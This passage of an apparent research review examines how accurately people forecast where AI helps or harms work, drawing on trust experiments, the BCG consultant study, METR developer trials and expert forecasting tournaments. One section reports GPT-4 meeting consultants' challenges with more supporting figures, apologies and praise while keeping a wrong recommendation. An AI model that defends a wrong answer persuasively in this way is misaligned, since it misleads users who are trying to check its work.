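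Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the gap came entirely from which errors they happened to see. An organization that tries out a system on a few cases could be swayed in the same way. It might end a trial after one bizarre error but continue after a more ordinary-looking one.

The parents who lost more trust didn't necessarily judge worse than the others. Dewey answers most questions well, but the experiment didn't test whether strange errors are a sign of worse performance in other systems. In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests that developers could give more weight in training to the errors that damage trust most. That would make a system's errors look more human, but unless it also made them rarer, users might trust the system more without better reason to.

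### What repeated feedback teaches

The 60 decisions involved only two kinds of task, and the researchers had marked each task's kind. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people learn a system's strengths across four subjects. In the study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The AI systems were early language models, chosen to score about as well on each subject as the people they were compared with.

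Estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but remained inaccurate. At the end, participants still rated the stronger AI systems about 0.6 questions per set above equally accurate people. They noticed some differences between subjects, but not how large these were. After one round with a weaker AI system, they lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including the two where their estimates had started too low.

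Participants expected an AI system's scores in different subjects to be more closely correlated than a person's, but the actual patterns were almost the same. People may judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans, while also assuming that AI's abilities are more uniform than any person's. That would make a jagged frontier especially hard for them to learn.

To delegate well, people also need to know their own limits. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) had people sort 100 photographs into categories. Some could hand any photograph to an image classifier that was right 77% of the time. They got 74.0% right, compared with 71.7% for people working alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the classifier instead passed people the photographs it had classified with low confidence, accuracy reached 87.0%.

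People willingly delegated the photographs they found difficult. But on photographs that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, their confidence was unrelated to how hard the photograph was, so they could not tell which of those they would get wrong.

In an experiment they added in 2021, Fügener and colleagues showed some participants the correct answer and the classifier's answer after each of 100 photographs. This feedback made no measurable difference. Participants who received it delegated 12.4% of the photographs to the classifier and got 54.4% right, while those without it delegated 12.0% and got 53.4% right. Both groups would have raised their accuracy by more than 20 percentage points by delegating every photograph. Accuracy was far lower than in the earlier experiments, so some participants may not have been paying much attention.

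People learn when to reject a system's advice if its errors follow a simple rule. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which an AI called Marvin advised online workers on whether objects were defective. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for rejecting it. A worker who always accepted Marvin's advice would therefore have earned nothing on average. Workers did better than that by learning which objects to reject, and they learned more easily when the pattern involved fewer features and had no random exceptions.

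An insurance claim has many more features than a colored shape. Gans models how this affects learning. The user tests the system on various tasks and assumes that similar tasks have similar error rates. If the user always tests the task they are least sure about, their greatest remaining uncertainty after *t* tests, *m*ₜ, satisfies

*m*ₜ ≤ 4*s*²*γ*ₜ/(*t* − *t*₀).

Here *s*² is the noise in each test, and *t*₀ is the number of tests needed to reduce the greatest uncertainty to the level of that noise. The term *γ*ₜ is the most information *t* tests could give about the whole map of error rates. It grows faster when tasks vary in more ways, which weakens the guarantee. Under one standard assumption about how smoothly error rates vary, halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks vary along one dimension, and about 20 times as many if they vary along ten.

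The inequality caps how much uncertainty can remain, so it guarantees a minimum rate of learning. It does not rule out faster learning, although Gans calls it a "speed limit" on mastery. It also assumes that users will test the system on tasks where it might fail badly, which a hospital or insurer may refuse to do on live cases. Gans's model still gives a reason to expect faster learning in narrow, standardized workflows than in open-ended work.

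### When the system changes

What people have learned about a system may be out of date once its developer updates it. Bansal and colleagues raised the accuracy of their AI system, Marvin, from 80% to 85% halfway through a game of 150 rounds. When the update only removed errors, workers' scores improved. When it also introduced errors on objects where workers had learned to trust Marvin, their scores fell below those of workers who had received no update.

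The researchers then checked whether ordinary retraining causes such changes. They trained simple statistical models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using records on criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger sample always improved performance, but the new models got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old ones had got right. A model's average score can therefore improve even when it fails on many cases it used to get right. The figures don't carry over to updates of large language models, because these were small models that started with little data.

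Gans examines the opposite case, in which an update makes a system at least as good at everything. A cautious user hands over a task only if its estimated error, plus a safety margin, is low enough. The user sees results only for those tasks, and treats the results as evidence only about similar tasks. An update that fixes tasks unlike any the user has tried therefore changes nothing for that user until they try one, which Gans calls the abstention trap. Users can still move from familiar tasks to similar ones. An insurer that finds a new version handles spoiled-food claims better than expected might try it on other small storm claims, but it would learn nothing about injury claims.

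The user in Gans's model generalizes too little, while the firm in Dreyfuss and Raux's model generalizes too much. Real people may do both. Kelly and colleagues' participants applied what they learned in one trivia subject to the next, but in the survey by Vafa and colleagues, respondents did not revise their expectations for most random pairs of questions. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalize between fields that seem to need related abilities, such as mathematics and physics, but not between mathematics and literature.

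## Experiments in companies on where AI helps

Most participants in the studies so far answered quiz questions, sorted pictures or played simple games. A few researchers have run experiments on professional work. They give AI, or information about how to use it, to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's results with everyone else's. Because the choice is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence of what the AI changed. It is weaker evidence of whether anyone could have predicted the change, since the researchers rarely ask for predictions.

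### Two assignments for 758 consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, formally published in 2026, reports a mid-2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. The experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. One group of 385 consultants developed a new product, and the other 373 worked on a strategy case. Everyone first did a similar assignment without AI. For the main assignment, the researchers randomly gave about a third of each group no AI, a third GPT-4, and a third GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts. The consultants had a reason to do well, because supervisors heard who was in the top 20% and the bottom 5% lost a recognition that counted toward their bonuses.

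The product was a shoe for a neglected market. The consultants worked through 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Business students graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. On a ten-point scale, the average grade was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the prompting overview. Specialists in shoe design later graded the same answers and found slightly larger gains.

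In the strategy case, the head of a fictional clothing company wanted to know which of its three brands to invest in. The consultants received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data, and wrote a memo recommending one brand. Details in the interviews changed the right answer, although the spreadsheet appeared to contain everything the consultants needed.

| Tools | Correct brand | Average time | Coherence of memo (out of 10) |
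|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Across both AI groups, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. (This is a 23% drop from the 84% without AI, although the paper's abstract says "19% less likely".) Consultants who had the prompting overview did worse than those with GPT-4 alone, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

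Without the overview, using GPT-4 saved consultants about 7 minutes a memo on the case but led to 14 more wrong recommendations per 100 memos. The time saved is worth it only if a wrong recommendation does less harm than losing about 49 minutes of a consultant's time, and a client who invests in the wrong brand will lose far more than that.

The coherence scores are more worrying for anyone who has to judge whether a system works. The graders did not know which brand was correct, much like a client reading the memo. By the paper's estimates, they gave wrong memos written with GPT-4 about 7, and correct memos written without it about 6. If BCG had run this as a pilot and asked readers to rate the memos, it would have concluded that GPT-4 was good at the task. An insurer could make the same mistake if its system wrote clear, well-argued letters explaining the wrong coverage decision.

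### How the designers found a task that GPT-4 failed

The researchers wanted a task that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would not. They started from the kind of case that BCG uses in job interviews, then tested and revised it several times until pasting the materials into GPT-4 produced a wrong answer. Mollick wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, that "it wasn't easy", because GPT-4 was more capable than the team had expected.

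The strategy case therefore can't show how common such tasks are in consulting. An insurer that searched for a claim its system gets wrong would find one whether the system failed on 1% of claims or on 30%. To estimate that share for consulting, the researchers would have had to test GPT-4 on a random sample of BCG's ordinary tasks. The paper acknowledges that relying on a single task is a limitation.

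The two assignments also differed in how they were graded. The shoe tasks had no correct answers, so graders scored their quality, whereas the brand recommendation was either right or wrong. GPT-4 improved the quality of the writing in both. If the shoe assignment had also contained a fact that changed the best plan, and the graders had not known about it, GPT-4 might have missed it and still scored just as well.

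The designers' success is weak evidence that people can predict where AI will fail. They identified a weakness in GPT-4, built a task around it, and correctly predicted that the task would mislead skilled professionals. But they could test GPT-4 on each draft of the task. A manager who approves a use of AI before any trial doesn't have such test results.

### What the consultants did with the answers

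The researchers never asked the consultants which tasks they expected GPT-4 to do well, whereas the software developers in a trial discussed in the next section did forecast how much AI would help them. Almost all the consultants with access to GPT-4 (97.6%) used it at least once, but this is weak evidence of what they expected, because their employer had given them the tool and encouraged them to use it. A consultant who thought GPT-4 had only a 50% chance of choosing the right brand might still have used it, planning to check the answer.

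A drop in accuracy can therefore come from a bad forecast, from a failure to catch an error in the AI's answer, or from both. Most of the consultants could solve the case themselves, since 84% of those without AI did. Of the 244 who had GPT-4, 159 still reached the right answer, so most either steered it away from the wrong brand or ignored it. On balance, though, about one in five of those with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand when they would have chosen the right one without it.

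Records of the chats give some idea of how this happened. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 244 consultants by how they worked. About 60%, the "cyborgs", went back and forth with GPT-4 at every stage. Another 27%, the "self-automators", gave it the whole job and changed little of its output. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of the self-automators, or about 29 people, changed nothing.

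The remaining 14%, the "centaurs", did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for limited jobs. One asked it for the formula for a market's growth rate, then calculated it in Excel. The centaurs chose the right brand more often than either other group, and Candelon and colleagues recommend their approach for decisions where accuracy matters most.

The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The consultants chose their own ways of working, and only about 34 of them were centaurs. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, an article for MIT's business school, reports that interviews with the centaurs suggested they were partly trying to avoid relying on AI too much. People that wary might have caught the error however they used the tool. Researchers would have to assign the method at random to find out whether the method itself helps.

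Checking GPT-4's answer by questioning GPT-4 often did not work. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 of the consultants who challenged its recommendation in the chat. GPT-4 typically responded with more figures in support of the same brand. If they persisted, it apologized and praised their questions but kept its conclusion. Some consultants became more convinced of a wrong answer after what they had reason to think was a careful check. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which in this case would have meant rereading the interviews.

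Professionals with relevant training and a financial reason to be right can thus be misled by a well-written wrong answer in their own field. This finding is about how people review AI output. We don't know whether the same consultants would have predicted GPT-4's failure if someone had described the case to them beforehand and asked for a probability.

### Would newer models change the result?

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well pick up the details in the interviews. No published study appears to have repeated the strategy case with a newer model. The paper predicts that tasks will cross the frontier as new models come out, so its results for this case should not guide decisions about AI today.

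In 2024, BCG published a follow-up in which consultants used ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their usual skills. On a modeling task, ChatGPT misled many of the consultants, and those using it scored nearly 25 percentage points below professional data scientists. But when the task was to check and correct statistical output from ChatGPT, consultants with AI scored 20 points higher than those without it. AI had generally not helped consultants review its output when they challenged GPT-4 about the brands. This may be because a statistical error is often visible in the output, while the mistake about the brands came from a detail that GPT-4 had left out.

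More recent evidence comes from testing models alone. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that leading models earn high scores on business cases under ordinary scoring but have much more trouble giving a complete answer. Under ordinary scoring, a memo that handled all the spreadsheet data well but overlooked one remark in an interview might also earn a high score.

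The same benchmark shows how hard it is to predict progress from one model to the next. Claude Fable 5 was much larger than earlier public models, and Anthropic had marketed it especially for software engineering, but it scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on these business cases. A firm that expected the newer model's strength in programming to carry over to strategy work would have been disappointed, at least on tasks like these.

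### The mapping problem

BCG's consultants received a task and a tool together, but an organization usually has the tool and has to work out which tasks to use it for. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) call this the mapping problem, which they define as finding where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. They ran an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups to test whether help with this problem improves results.

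All the startups received access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work, teams and business models around AI. The others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Because all the firms had the same technology, any difference in results had to come from what they learned.

The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They sought 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labor did not change.

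*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes what some of the startups built. A field services startup replaced the separate work of a dispatcher, a bookkeeper, a scheduler and collections staff with a chain of AI modules. Another automated its bidding, from sorting opportunities and checking compliance to setting a price. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week program without hiring technical staff.

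The largest revenue gains were in the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup may have gained much less than the average. The case studies also covered teams and business models, so some of the extra revenue may have come from changes that had little to do with AI. The control group's workshops reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, because general advice on entrepreneurship was probably less inspiring than accounts of firms that had rebuilt themselves.

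Still, the experiment provides rare evidence about the uses firms miss, because the control group's lower revenue gives an estimate of what missing them costs. These startups had the models, credits and training, but seem to have missed valuable uses anyway. Many may never have thought of those uses, which is a different mistake from considering a use and wrongly judging that AI couldn't do it.

Finding more uses for AI is also different from predicting which will be reliable. Suppose a firm thinks of 100 uses and a quarter turn out to be reliable, which gives it 25. If it reads some case studies and thinks of 144, and a quarter are again reliable, it has 36. The firm is better off, but its forecasts may not have improved, and it now has 108 unreliable uses to rule out instead of 75.

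How much those extra failures matter depends on the firm. A young company can often try a doubtful use and abandon it within a week, so its deployment threshold is low, and a few big successes can make up for many failed attempts. In a hospital, one failure may injure a patient. Hospitals also have the mapping problem, and similar case studies might help them solve it, but they would need much better predictions or much safer trials before acting on a longer list of uses.

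### The same advice in different hands

When AI gives advice, the result also depends on what people do with it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from food stalls to poultry farms. In the second half of 2023, about half received a WhatsApp assistant based on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a standard business guide.

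On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to compare businesses that were doing well before the experiment with those that were doing badly. The assistant reduced the weaker businesses' performance by nearly 10% and may have raised the stronger ones' by about 15%. The evidence for the harm is stronger, because only the result for the weaker businesses remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

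*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* finds that neither the questions owners asked nor the advice they received seems to account for the gap between weaker and stronger businesses. For each of the ten main topics, such as managing money or attracting customers, the two groups' shares of questions differed by less than 3 percentage points. The February 2024 draft had attributed the gap to owners of weaker businesses asking for help with harder problems. That would have been direct evidence that people lose money by misjudging what AI can do, but the final version drops this explanation.

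The owners differed in which advice they acted on. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, some much better than others. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, owners of weaker businesses more often chose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can cost money without solving the underlying problem. Owners of stronger businesses more often made changes that suited their circumstances. One arranged backup power for blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to an internet café.

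This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because it randomized who received the assistant but not which suggestions each owner followed. Stronger businesses may also have had more cash, and an owner who can't afford gaming accessories may cut prices because they have no better option.

At BCG, the weaker performers seemed to gain the most. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that on the shoe assignment, consultants in the bottom half improved by 31% over their earlier task, compared with 11% for the top half. Part of that gap would probably have appeared without AI, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next. But there is also a good reason for the two studies to differ, since consultants could paste a competent press release from GPT-4 straight into the assignment,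 while shopkeepers had to decide which of several reasonable-sounding ideas would work in their shop. GPT-4 had no information about the shop beyond what the shopkeeper had typed.

For uses of this second kind, an organization can't base its prediction on the system alone. A retailer that tried such an assistant in its best-run stores might see sales rise by 15%. If it then extended the assistant to its struggling stores because of that result, sales there might fall.

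## Expert forecasts and ratings compared with results

Unlike the BCG experiment, some studies have asked experts for forecasts before the results were known. An organization can consult people who know the work, people who know AI, or people with a record of good forecasting. All three groups have made errors, though of different kinds.

### Developers who expected to save time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities. The 16 participants were programmers who maintain large open-source projects, software whose code anyone can read and help to write. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

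Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took an average of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. They could skip the AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

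The developers forecast, on average, that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. Such a task actually took 119 minutes with AI (95% confidence interval 102 to 139). METR also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them for accuracy. On average, the economists forecast 61 minutes and the machine-learning experts forecast 62. All three groups expected AI to save time, but it made the work slower. The developers' forecast was the closest.

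The outsiders had some reason for optimism, since Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found speedups of 21% and 56%. Those experiments used tasks invented for the study, such as writing a very basic web server, while the projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

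After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time, by an estimated 20%. They may have misjudged the effect because a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. METR (2025) considers the finding that people misjudge the speedup from AI much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down.

The developers did have some idea of where AI would help more. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers expected to save. AI did not slow them down on the group where they expected to save the most, at least a third of their time, and it slowed them most on the group where they expected to save the least. Their forecasts therefore had some discrimination but very poor calibration. A developer who had used AI only on the most promising third of tasks would have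 avoided the slowdown but not gained much. The groups are small, so this is suggestive at best.

The trial measured how much time AI saved people, not whether AI could do the tasks alone. Even correct code can slow developers down if they have to read every line, as 75% of those in the trial said they did. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working by itself, could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects but left out tests or documentation. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted that the model could write the core code and still have misjudged its effect on developers' time.

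But the trial does provide some evidence about feasibility judgments. The developers could always decline to use AI, so with perfect judgment they would have lost no time. They used it on most of the tasks where it was allowed, and on average they would have finished sooner without it.

### The same experiment with newer tools

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

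METR thinks AI probably saves more time than the experiment measured, because the most enthusiastic users were missing. More developers refused to take part, since they did not want to do half their work without AI and METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. If AI saved 4% of the time on the tasks developers submitted and 50% on the quarter of their work they held back, the experiment would measure a 4% saving, although the real saving would be 15.5%.

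This argument depends only on developers being able to roughly rank their tasks by how much AI speeds them up. The first trial found that they could, although their estimates of the speedup were far too high. METR also found it hard to measure time for people who ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited. It concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

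The 2025 result therefore shouldn't guide decisions about current coding tools, but it is still good evidence about forecasters, who were wrong about the tools they had at the time. The original developers first forecast a 24% saving, which is well within the range that METR's second experiment estimated for them, so that forecast might have been roughly right for the tools of a year later.

Surveys can't establish the size of the gain. METR (2026) reported in May that respondents estimated a median speedup of 3 times from AI. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value is not the same as speed, so both results could be true. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, which METR suggests may be because they had its earlier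 findings in mind.

### Test scores that came years early

Experts have more often underestimated than overestimated how models will score on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The AI questions covered three benchmarks (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

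On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The experts had given the Olympiad gold, which came in July 2025, a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

The experts may have been more accurate about AI because people expect more of their own fields than outsiders do, and AI progressed quickly, rather than because knowing about AI helps more than knowing how to forecast. On the same tournament's climate technology questions, the experts also predicted more progress than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

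Individual forecasters in the two groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

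Experts on biological risk made a similar mistake about a test closer to their own work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched one by April 2025, within months of the survey.

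The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted in a comment under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved 5, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them. Ability therefore rose less than the score did, but the forecast was still about five years off.

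*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and the uncertainty each expert expresses accounts for the other half. The forecast a firm gets from a single expert therefore depends partly on which expert it consults.

The panel has since raised its forecasts, though perhaps not by enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the spring 2026 survey asked for the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. A new model had nearly reached the median forecast before the survey closed.

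Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd, who sits on the panel, also underestimated progress in mathematics. He says this was partly because he assumed a pace halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster trend continued.

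Some forecasters have done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly newcomers to AI who expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and within about 13 percentage points on two more. On the fifth, a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench, the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%. Based on the reasons people gave, Epoch AI suspects that many did not extend the existing trend on Cybench, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

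### Forecasting what beginners can do with AI

In a 2025 trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of that summer. Beforehand, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many would complete the three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

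| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About 5 of 76 people succeeded without AI and about 4 of 77 with it, too few to tell whether AI helped a little or did slight harm. The trial still shows that the forecasts for the AI group were too high. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, but 27% is very unlikely.

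The virologists know this work best, but their forecasts were the furthest off. Most of their error came from overestimating beginners rather than AI. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed with the internet alone, and they expected AI to raise that rate by a third. The superforecasters expected AI to double the rate they had forecast for the internet alone. People who have done a task for years may forget how hard it was to learn. A claims director could make the same mistake by assuming that new staff will notice when the AI's answer about an exclusion clause doesn't fit the case.

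Parry and colleagues warn that comparisons between the groups are uncertain because the groups were small. The differences were not statistically significant, although superforecasters came out lowest and virologists highest in more than three-quarters of random resamples of the data. This one trial also doesn't prove that superforecasters understand AI better. They expected less from AI than the experts did, both here and in 2022, so they were more accurate when AI did worse than expected and less accurate when it did better. Their 8% forecast for the group without AI is better evidence of skill, since it doesn't depend on any view of AI.

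Biosecurity experts underestimated how well a model would do on a virology test, then overestimated how well beginners would do with the help of such models. One possible reason is that a beginner may not think to ask a question the model could answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the trial with beginners, points out that benchmarks don't show whether beginners can get expert-level answers out of a model or apply them in long, complicated work.

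After seeing the results, the forecasters sharply revised their predictions. Their median prediction for the AI group in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was only 7%, rising to 11% by 2030. This could be an overcorrection, since METR's developers seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it within a year or so. Forecasters who assume that beginners will improve slowly could be repeating their mistake about test scores.

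### Ratings of thousands of job tasks

No forecasting tournament covers the particular tasks an insurer needs forecasts about, such as checking coverage. Researchers have instead asked people to rate long lists of job tasks, mostly from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) counts a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes. Like the forecasts in METR's trial, these ratings are predictions of time saved, but nobody then timed the work to check them.

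The raters were the paper's authors and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so they knew AI better than they knew the jobs. An early version of GPT-4 also rated the tasks. On whether a language model alone would be enough for a task, it agreed with the human ratings about 81% of the time, but the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only about 0.22.

Both figures can be true because most tasks are unexposed by this measure. Suppose two raters each mark 15 out of 100 tasks as exposed. If they choose at random, they will agree on about 75 tasks, nearly all of which neither marked. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.22, they will agree on about 80, but the second rater will mark only about 5 of the first rater's 15. A firm looking for uses of AI cares about the tasks marked as exposed, and that list would depend heavily on who drew it up.

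In early 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about the tasks they would like AI to take over, and asked 52 AI experts what agents were capable of. This gives a fuller picture of what workers want, but the judgment of what AI can do still comes from people who build agents and may never have done the jobs in question. METR's trial suggests that they would overestimate the time AI saves.

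Researchers have checked such ratings against records of how people use AI. *Working with AI* (2025) analyzes 200,000 conversations people had with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. Across occupations, its measure of how well AI suits the work correlates at 0.73 with the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. The ratings underestimated AI's relevance to some information-based jobs, such as proofreading and software development.

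Anthropic has published a similar measure based on use of its Claude models. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.64 between that measure and the same ratings across 756 occupations, and the paper's own best rating method reaches 0.69. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with newer data, compares its exposure scores with workers' reports of their own AI use. The correlation is about 0.57, so the scores account for roughly a third of the variation in AI use between occupations.

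These correlations are respectable for ratings that took only a moment each, but they are easier to achieve than they look. Copywriters predictably use chatbots more than roofers do, so a rating that only separated desk jobs from manual ones would correlate with use across the whole economy. An insurer choosing between the coverage check and the fraud check is comparing tasks within one occupation, and a correlation across occupations doesn't show whether the ratings are accurate for that comparison.

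Use doesn't prove reliability either, because people often fix what AI produces, and conversation logs don't show how much they fixed. Judging by screen recordings, the developers in METR's study used AI on about five in six of the tasks that allowed it, so measuring use would have suggested that AI suited software maintenance when it was actually slowing them down. The ratings and the usage data could both overstate reliability if raters and users share an exaggerated idea of what AI can do. Use can also understate reliability, since a hospital may avoid AI for a task that AI does well because of privacy rules, or because nobody has thought of using it.

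### Whether the errors share a direction

Experts have sometimes been too optimistic about AI and sometimes too pessimistic, so an organization cannot correct their forecasts by a fixed amount.

| What people forecast | Median or average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in developers' task time with AI, early 2025 (machine-learning experts) | 38% less | 19% more |
| Beginners completing the laboratory tasks with AI, 2025 | 27% | 5.2% |
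| Best score on a benchmark of software fixes, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on very hard mathematics problems, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on very hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Experts expected too much in the first two rows, where people used AI to do something. In most of the benchmark rows, where a model took a test by itself, experts were about right or expected too little. Experts may underestimate models and overestimate what people will do with them, but this pattern doesn't establish it.

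The revenue figure fits this pattern less well, because forecasters expected barely half of the actual revenue, and companies earn revenue only when people use their models. But spending is a poor measure of benefit, since the developers in METR's study chose tools that slowed them down. Forecasts about the economy as a whole have been more accurate. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to have had little effect on growth or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

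Another possible explanation for the results in the table is that experts overestimate current tools and underestimate how fast new ones will improve. The developers and beginners used models that existed when the experts made their forecasts, whereas most of the other rows concern models that did not exist yet. The virology test is some evidence against this explanation, because a model passed it only months after experts had forecast that this was years away. But two trials, both with models from 2025, are too few to distinguish between the explanations.

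The direction of the error also depends on who is forecasting. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had instead been surprised by how fast progress was. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as their scenario had predicted for five months later.

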